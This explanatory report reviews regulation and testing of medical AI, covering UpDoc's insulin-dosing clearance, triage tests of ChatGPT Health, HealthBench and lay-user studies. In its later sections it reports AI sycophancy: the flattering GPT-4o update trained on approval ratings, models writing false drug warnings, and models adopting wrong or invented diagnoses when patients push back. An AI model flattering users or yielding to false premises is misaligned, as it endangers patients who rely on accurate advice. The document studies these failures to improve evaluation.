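| EU authorities | The maker, through its labels, instructions, marketing and clinical evaluation; national authorities and courts can disagree | IIa if it informs diagnosis or treatment, rising to IIb or III with the possible harm | Clinical evaluation and risk management file, which a notified body reviews from class IIa upwards |
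| MHRA (Great Britain) | The maker, through its claims; the MHRA also considers functionality and discounts contradictory disclaimers | Often I; higher if it allows direct diagnosis | Clinical evidence; self-declaration in class I, Approved Body review above it |
| TGA (Australia) | The supplier, through its labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents; the TGA can disagree | IIa for diagnosis or treatment advice, rising to IIb or III with the severity of the condition | Clinical evidence and conformity assessment, which may come from a recognised overseas regulator, then entry in the national register |

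## UpDoc: what a cleared device with a language model had to show

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281), an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The clearance drew little notice until June 2026, when the company, UpDoc (2026), announced it as the first for medical software that uses "patient-facing large language models". The claim to be first comes from the company, not the FDA. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) left open whether the announcement referred to a newer clearance, but HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) identifies it as K253281.

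UpDoc tells patients to change a drug dose, a function that none of the consumer regulatory routes available to ChatGPT Health would allow. Its clearance gives some idea of the evidence the FDA accepts for this function.

### How the device works

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and cloud software made up of a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service". The device is available only on prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

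Suppose a man takes 20 units of glargine, a long-acting insulin, every evening. With some invented numbers, the process would go like this:

1. His doctor enters a treatment plan in the portal. It contains his starting dose, a maximum dose, a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL for his blood glucose before breakfast, and a rule that adds 2 units if his weekly average is above the target.
2. Each morning he reports his glucose, insulin, meals and any symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. A connected glucose meter can also send its readings directly.
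3. If he speaks or chats, the conversational component collects this information as data, such as a glucose of 168 and a dose of 20.
4. A fixed algorithm applies the doctor's rule. His average for the week is 165, so it raises the dose to 22 units.
5. The app tells him the new dose, and his doctor can see the record in the portal.

No change can exceed 20% of the dose unless the doctor chooses otherwise. The dose can increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and decrease daily, but repeated decreases prompt a review by the clinician.

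UpDoc does not interpret symptoms. If the man reports one that his plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may mean a lower dose. If he reports one that the plan doesn't mention, such as a new rash, the software locks and tells him to seek medical attention.

### What the record says about the language model

Neither the decision summary nor the company's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, mentions a language model or generative AI. Both refer to an "UpDoc Agent" that patients can talk to, and both make clear that the dose comes from the clinician's settings. The FDA also requires later versions to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. This is good evidence that no language model calculates the dose, but the documents do not identify the technology the agent uses to talk to patients.

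The evidence that the device uses a language model comes mainly from the company. Fox reported in *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers* in January 2024 that UpDoc's technology used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. The device was cleared almost two years later, and the cleared version may use different ones. Innolitics infers from UpDoc's patents and the FDA record that a language model turns the patient's words into structured facts, passes them to the fixed algorithm and communicates the result.

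This is plausible, but it is still unclear whether the model writes the dose instruction itself or the software inserts the number into a fixed sentence. If the model writes the sentence, it could misstate a dose that the algorithm calculated correctly.

After the FDA published its discussion paper in August 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. The article also says that no device on the market uses the technology "in a regulated way". It quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, without mentioning his company's clearance.

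These statements conflict with UpDoc's announcement, since a large language model is generative AI. The spokesperson may have been counting only devices in which generative AI produces the medical output, or only those whose FDA record describes the use of generative AI, and either count would leave out UpDoc. But if UpDoc has described its product accurately, at least one FDA-cleared device uses generative AI. A more defensible claim is that the FDA has not publicly identified any authorised device as using it.

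### A dose calculator among the lung-function calculators

UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System, made by Hygieia, which also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets up each product, and the patient uses it at home. UpDoc supports 14 insulin products and d-Nav supports 11. More importantly, unlike d-Nav, UpDoc accepts speech and chat, takes account of symptoms and can lock.

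Both devices fall under a regulation called "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". Innolitics' *K253281* (2025) quotes the regulation's definition, which describes a device that calculates normal lung-function values from empirical equations. Insulin-dosing software also puts a few measurements into a set formula, though it has nothing to do with lung function. The FDA has a separate product code for drug-dose calculators under this regulation, and d-Nav already had that code. The regulation also covers software that guides fluid treatment for burns.

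The regulation was written when software was simpler, and it puts these calculators in Class II. Innolitics notes that the regulation lacks the detailed special controls the FDA often writes when it grants a De Novo request. If UpDoc had needed a De Novo, the FDA could have written controls for conversational software, such as a required test of how accurately the software records what patients report. Later products would have had to meet those controls too.

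The 510(k) route required UpDoc to show that its device was as safe and effective as d-Nav, but not that patients do better with the device than without it. The FDA had doubts in 2024 about this route for generative AI, but it found the two products substantially equivalent less than three months after receiving the application. UpDoc's summary concludes that its device raises no new issues of safety or effectiveness, but neither summary explains why the conversational component raised none. Innolitics thinks the reason was probably the device's narrow use and fixed dosing logic.

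### What UpDoc submitted

| Evidence | What the published record reports | What it does not report |
|---|---|---|
| Software testing | Tests across anticipated uses, a risk analysis, and documentation for a "major level of concern" because of the possible harm from insulin advice | How accurately the software records what patients say |
| Human factors | Patients with varied experience of technology, and clinicians, could carry out all critical tasks safely | Number of participants, the tasks, or any error rates |
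| Cybersecurity | Testing under FDA guidance | Whether anyone tried to manipulate the conversation |
| Clinical data | None; "No clinical testing was performed" | Effects on blood glucose or rates of low blood sugar |

The human factors studies are the most relevant to conversational failures because they involved representative users operating the device. Such a study could show that people misunderstand a spoken instruction, but it is less likely to detect that a model records one reading in 500 incorrectly, because these studies tend to be small.

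The FDA's reviewers saw the full submission, which would have been far more detailed than the two summaries and may contain tests of the conversation. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe UpDoc cannot learn from the public record how often it mishears or misunderstands patients.

The lack of clinical data is common. The epocrates article *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), which summarises a study in PLOS Digital Health, reports that companies had validated almost all authorised AI devices only on accuracy or other indirect measures. UpDoc's omission is easier to defend for the dosing rules than for the conversation, because a clinician chooses the rules and d-Nav worked in a similar way.

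### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make certain later changes without a new 510(k). The company has to describe the changes beforehand, along with the tests that each must pass. The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also has five:

- adjusting defaults and definitions, such as the usual glucose target or what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar
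- adding new insulin products
- adding dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- improving the interface, including support for languages such as Spanish and Mandarin
- accepting data in new ways, for example from Apple's health software.

Every automated test must pass, and data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly. Clinical experts review the changes, and the company must tell users about them.

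This works well for a calculator, because a tester can check that adding a new insulin product leaves the old calculations unchanged. It is less suited to conversation. The plan treats a new language as an interface change, but a language model may understand symptoms less reliably in Mandarin than in English. The plan does provide for human factors evaluations depending on risk, and these might reveal a serious problem.

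Neither summary lists replacing the language model among the agreed changes. Under the ordinary rule, UpDoc would need a new 510(k) if the replacement could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the company would be the first to judge whether it could.

### The Stanford trial

In its announcement, UpDoc says the platform follows "a landmark clinical trial led by its founders at Stanford Medicine". *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The trial enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust once-daily insulin, and randomly assigned half of them to use a voice application on an Amazon smart speaker. This group reported their glucose and insulin use to the application each day, and it gave them doses under a protocol their clinician had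 chosen. The other half kept an online log, and their clinicians adjusted their insulin as usual.

| Result over 8 weeks | Voice application (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached their glucose goal | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average share of insulin taken as prescribed | 83% | 50% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
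| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Non-severe episodes of low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

These differences are large for such a small trial, most likely because the application changed people's doses more than four times as often as usual care did. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because glucose got worse under usual care. The figures for insulin taken come from patients' own logs, and someone who skipped the log may still have taken the insulin. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but only 16 people used the application, for eight weeks, so even a fairly common danger could have been missed.

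The trial tested an earlier application, not the version the FDA cleared. Nayak and colleagues describe their application as "rules based and deterministic", and they finished developing it in February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It ran on Amazon's Alexa and handled only once-daily insulin, whereas UpDoc also covers mealtime and premixed insulin. The company was founded three months after the trial ended, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026).

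UpDoc has blurred this difference. Fox reports that the company's 2024 announcement presented the 81% and 25% figures as results for its platform, which by then used several language models. The trial is reasonable evidence that frequent dose changes under a doctor's rules help patients, but it cannot show whether a language model handles the daily conversations as safely as the scripted system did.

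### Failures the fixed algorithm cannot catch

The main danger with a fixed algorithm is that it receives the wrong facts. Suppose the man says, "It was 168 yesterday, but I've just checked and it's 68." A reading of 68 is low, and the app should probably tell him to eat something sweet. If the model records 168 as today's reading, he won't get that warning, and the algorithm will treat his glucose as high and may later raise his dose. A connected meter would avoid this mistake. The 20% limit would reduce the harm from any one dose change, but not from the missed warning.

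Missed symptoms are harder to protect against. The man might say he has been shaky before breakfast but is sure it is only the coffee. Shakiness is a common sign of low blood sugar. If the model records no symptoms because of his explanation, nothing would prompt the software to lock or lower the dose. This would be an alignment failure like the one with St John's wort, and it would disable a safeguard that depends on accurate reporting.

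UpDoc may well prevent this by asking about each symptom separately and reading the answers back. A sensible test would run the system through many conversations in which patients play down symptoms, correct themselves or report two readings at once, and count how often the stored data are wrong. The published record contains no such result. It also doesn't describe what the agent does if the man asks whether he can skip tonight's dose. A model that tends to agree with users could undermine a correct instruction when it answers that question.

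### Why a general assistant cannot take the same route

UpDoc could use a fixed algorithm because doctors already adjust insulin by rules that software can follow. No such rules exist for diagnosing someone who asks ChatGPT why she is always tired. The model has to decide what to ask, which causes to consider and how urgent the problem may be, so its maker cannot limit it to collecting data for a safer, fixed algorithm.

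The lock is equally hard for a general-purpose assistant to copy. UpDoc can stop at any symptom outside the plan because it only adjusts insulin and the patient has a doctor to contact. An assistant that stopped at every symptom its maker had not listed would refuse many of the questions people bring to it. A general-purpose assistant also has no obvious predicate, since no device on the market appears to be intended to answer any health question from anyone.

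OpenAI could build an insulin calculator into ChatGPT and seek clearance for that function alone. The clearance would not cover the rest of the conversation, where a user could ask whether to take a few units more than the calculated dose. OpenAI would have to keep the general model from overriding the calculator.

The law firm Steptoe predicts in its newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, that later companies will let the model make a little more of the decision with each product. UpDoc is moving in that direction. In September 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system, in an initiative that OpenAI has joined. ARPA-H plans to work with the FDA on a regulatory framework for patient-facing clinical AI, which suggests that ARPA-H does not expect the rules for dose calculators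 to be enough.

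## Tests of triage and of advice used by lay people

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 without having to show any regulator how it handles emergencies. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report that it under-triaged 52% of emergency cases, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. The press covered this figure widely, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

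### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They sent each of the 60 resulting cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care (for example, because of insurance or transport), and whether the message included an anchoring statement, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

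ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case. Three physicians had independently chosen the correct level beforehand, using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. In half of the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels. In the other half only one level was right, with these results:

| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
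| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

The errors in the top row are all over-triage, meaning that ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than necessary. Most were mild, such as recommending a doctor's appointment to someone who could have stayed at home, and none sent a patient to the emergency department. The errors in the bottom row are more serious. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

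Those 64 responses covered only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one version, the patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief and had slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health's answer identified this as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the error. The answer then played the sign down on the grounds that he could still speak in full sentences and the findings did not prove respiratory failure.

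The product told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) to go to the hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it did not. All five misses came from the version with lab results, and some of those responses called the patient's potassium and creatinine reassuring. Five misses are too few to prove much, but they are a concern for a product whose main attraction is reading users' lab results.

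Lab results and other findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly by reducing recommendations for unnecessary appointments. For example, ChatGPT Health no longer sent a patient with a sore throat to a doctor when it was given a negative strep test. Normal results seem to make the assistant recommend less urgent care, which is right for a sore throat but can be wrong for diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA).

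In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the case. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises textbook emergencies but struggles when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing.

In the cases with two acceptable levels, anchoring statements raised the share of changed answers from 3% to 13%. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the answers that changed after an anchoring statement stayed within the acceptable range. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule out an important difference.

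### Crisis messages

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the US suicide and crisis lifeline. The researchers tested it with messages about a 27-year-old patient who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks and had considered an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms. When the message also included normal blood test results, which do not make a suicidal patient any safer, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

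A referee asked whether this was specific to one vignette, so the researchers added five more scenarios. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients who had, roughly the reverse of what a crisis safeguard should do.

In the overdose case, ChatGPT Health's written answer recommended care within 24–48 hours whether or not the banner appeared, and the physicians had accepted that level of urgency. But when the banner was missing, the patient did not get the lifeline link it provides.

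### How much of the result comes from the format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the test did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go, and called it "a misleading reflection" of real-world performance. According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it had designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety. In July, OpenAI began opening the product to all US adults.

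OpenAI is right about the format. The researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick a level even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI's criticism is weaker against the banner results because, whatever the format, a safeguard should not switch off when a suicidal person mentions a blood test.

The journal's referees had raised similar doubts in the *Peer Review File*. One pointed out that real users write long, messy messages, and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health. Another objected that if race, sex and the other details barely changed the answers, the researchers had not really tested the model 960 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the assistant probably does better on tidy cases, because real users leave things out. That is plausible, but real users can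 also answer the assistant's questions, which might improve the advice.

The best evidence on the format comes from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also rewrote the cases in a patient's words, keeping all the facts, and varied how the model had to answer. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage changed a great deal:

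| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | One letter for one of four levels | 21% |

Most of the answers behind the 50% figure were sensible, even though the figure appears to confirm the Mount Sinai result. For DKA without lab results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today", so the two AI judges that scored the free-text answers often put this advice under "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

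The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

The asthma vignette without test results was the only one that the models got wrong with the original prompt, and they did badly on it in every format. The correct answer is disputed. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the models' answers did not agree that this patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, but Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay. One doctor's disagreement with three who worked from guidelines does not overturn the answer key, but most of the 52% depends on this one condition.

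Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable to them in Australia, where access was still limited. They also dropped a claim from an earlier version of their paper that more natural conversation fixes the models' triage. Their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Still, 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses in real use.

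About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. The conversation ended there, so neither team learned how the models would have continued. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one in which scripted patient replies answer the model's questions before anyone scores its advice.

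### How overall accuracy can hide missed emergencies

Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant whether they need to go to hospital now, and 200 of them (2%) do. Assistant A misses half of the emergencies, about the rate in the Mount Sinai test, and sends 3% of the other people to hospital unnecessarily. Assistant B is more cautious, missing only 5% of the emergencies but sending 8% of the other people to hospital unnecessarily.

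| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly told they can wait | 9,506 of 9,800 | 9,016 of 9,800 |
| Unnecessary hospital trips | 294 | 784 |
| Correctly sent to hospital | 100 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Emergencies told to wait | 100 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 96.1% | 92.1% |

Assistant A is four percentage points more accurate than Assistant B but misses ten times as many emergencies. Replacing A with B would lead to 490 more unnecessary trips and 90 fewer missed emergencies, or between five and six extra trips for each additional emergency caught. That seems worthwhile for a condition like diabetic ketoacidosis, though staff in a crowded emergency department might disagree.

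Assistant A's users would have little reason to suspect a problem, because 99% of the 9,606 people it tells to wait can safely do so. If emergencies were rarer, at 0.5% of users, its overall accuracy would rise to 96.8% even though it would still miss half of the emergencies.

Results for recent models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on 150 responses from each of three models to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of the high-risk ones. The figures were 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. High-risk cases made up a third of this test but are probably much rarer among real users, so missed emergencies would affect an overall rate from real use even less. Any test of how well an assistant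 escalates emergencies, including the benchmark the FDA has proposed, should therefore report missed emergencies separately.

### HealthBench and what a rubric measures

OpenAI relies heavily on HealthBench to evaluate its models' health answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader compares it with a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. For the question about sertraline and St John's wort, a reply might gain points for naming serotonin syndrome and suggesting a call to a pharmacist, and lose points for saying the combination is safe.

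The grader, GPT-4.1, is itself a language model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI found the grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives these scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
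| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

A score of 58 reflects the share of available points that the answers earned, so it does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. A good answer can leave out several items that a physician listed. Long answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. The company believes that the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, and it recommends the Professional version, which covers clinicians' questions, for measuring further progress. The more informative test is therefore now further from what patients ask, though the recommendation may be sensible for developers.

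The models do well against doctors by these measures. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote answers that scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models. In June, OpenAI also reported that a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those other physicians wrote without AI, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI did not state in its post whether the panel knew which answers came from a model.

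HealthBench and the Mount Sinai test can give very different impressions of similar models. OpenAI's chart of GPT-5 results shows that the small reasoning version had an error rate of 1.4% on HealthBench's urgent conversations. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health, which ran on a small reasoning version of GPT-5, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The tests used different cases and scoring, so the figures do not contradict each other, but either figure alone would mislead a regulator.

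A rubric also grades replies to prewritten messages, so it cannot show whether a real user would have mentioned the important symptom, read the whole answer or acted on it.

### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when lay people use LLMs themselves. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

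The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

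The transcripts show roughly where the information got lost:

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 91–99% |
| Model talks to a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The drop between the top two rows is partly due to what participants told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message left out important information. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards a narrow answer.

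The models also contributed to the loss. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The further drop to the final answer happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

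The scores are out of date, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and all three models are far behind those of 2026. Newer models should lose less information at the start if they ask better questions, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant does. It is harder to say whether people have become better at choosing among the suggestions. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results with real users.

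The setting was also artificial. A participant reading about a headache does not feel it, is not frightened, and cannot answer questions that the scenario does not cover. Real patients might give better information because they can answer such questions, or worse information because they are in pain.

### Evidence that assistants help

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from use by clinicians rather than patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, a language model tool at Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care centres in Nairobi. Penda had tried decision trees, which did not cover the variety of cases, and then an earlier language model tool. It redesigned the tool to step in at key moments without overwhelming clinicians with alerts. HIT Consultant (2026), reporting on an OpenAI product launch, states that the tool reduced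 diagnostic and treatment errors in routine care.

This evidence comes from real clinics, unlike that from the triage test and the Oxford study. But a clinician examined the patient, decided what to enter and judged the advice. The woman with the sertraline has to do all of that alone, so the result does not apply to her.

In a 2026 study, 98 patients at a clinic in Boston talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched each conversation live. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a chat for any of the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

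That is encouraging, but 98 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. The study also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. Every patient already had an appointment, so the chatbot did not have to persuade anyone to seek care, and a doctor was available to catch its mistakes.

In a study by Cotte and colleagues, a symptom assessment platform, which is a narrower tool than a general assistant, reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the study. Such a platform asks the questions, so patients don't have to know what is worth mentioning. A general assistant could ask questions too, but the user usually has to begin.

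### Failures that appear only with a person involved

A company does not need human participants to discover that a crisis banner disappears when a message includes normal blood test results. It can send the same message with and without the results. Written cases can also reveal when a model explains away signs of an asthma emergency, provided the test includes more than textbook emergencies and does not depend on a single answer format.

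Other failures depend on what the user does, such as leaving out the symptom that matters, asking too narrow a question, picking the wrong suggestion from a list or ignoring good advice. A model can therefore score very well on HealthBench and still leave its users no better informed than a search engine would.

Simulated patients are not yet a good substitute for real people. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the participants, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulations also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer that relied on them would have overestimated how well the product worked and might have fixed the wrong problems.

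The human factors studies that UpDoc submitted to the FDA tested whether real people could carry out set tasks on a device with a narrow purpose. For a general assistant, testers would have to let people describe a problem in their own words and then check what they decided to do. Neither the FDA's wellness guidance nor its enforcement discretion requires such a test.

A company could afford to run such a test on every major new model, so cost is not a good reason to skip it. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in eight weeks.

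## Tests of sycophancy, false confidence and fading warnings

Sycophancy means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The assistant was sycophantic when it agreed with the woman on sertraline that her shakiness was probably nerves. A company can accidentally make a model sycophantic by training it on which answers people like.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

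In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. If the woman gives a thumbs-up to "it's probably nerves" and a thumbs-down to "call your pharmacist today", a signal based on her ratings favours the more dangerous answer. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites research that found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and concluded that the likely cause was their training rather than a quirk of any one system.

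The best-documented case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

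Before release, the update did generally well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like the answers is a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because a sycophantic model should do well in it. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

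### Requests that rest on a false premise

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would write misleading drug advice that they had the knowledge to recognise as false. They chose 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name. Tylenol, for example, is the same drug as acetaminophen (paracetamol). Their earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. They then asked each model to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic instead.

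The researchers also tried adding two hints to the request, a statement that the model could refuse and an instruction to recall how the two names were related before answering.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | At least 66%, mostly without explaining the error |

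Simply telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o that they could refuse raised their refusal rates to just over 60%. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, worked better. After training on 300 examples of good refusals, GPT-4o-mini refused 100% of misleading requests about a separate set of cancer drugs, up from 12%, and Llama 3 8B refused 99%, up from 30%.

These models are old, and writing a letter on request is not quite the same as agreeing with a patient. But a few words of instruction could hardly have had such a large effect if the models had lacked the knowledge. All five would have scored nearly full marks on a test that only involved matching brand names to generics. To detect the failure, a tester has to follow the factual question with a request that makes sense only if the fact is false. The second hint is hard to use in practice because the developer would have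 to know in advance which fact each user had got wrong.

Newer models have a related problem with ordinary questions. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum, all of them ones where doctors had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In an example based on such a case, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to take out a splinter. The doctors on the research team judged that she needed emergency care.

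On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers but still gave the information requested in 73%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%. When the researchers gave the models a list of the patient's false assumptions, GPT-5 still gave the information in 60% of its answers and Claude in 33%.

The scoring was strict, because an answer that told the woman to go to hospital but also explained how to remove a splinter counted as a failure, even though she might well have gone. But physicians who read ten of GPT-5's answers that contained a correction found that in three of them the correction took up 5% or less of the text. A single question can reveal this failure if the grader checks what else the answer helps the patient to do.

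### Answers that change when the user objects

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 diagnostic cases. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two widely used assistants in October 2026. Each model read a case and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then objected three times without adding any symptoms, usually insisting on a particular wrong diagnosis.

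When the patient's diagnosis was wrong but plausible, the models adopted it 32.1% of the time on average. Claude did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Some models accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, accepted them half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of conversations, and Claude never did.

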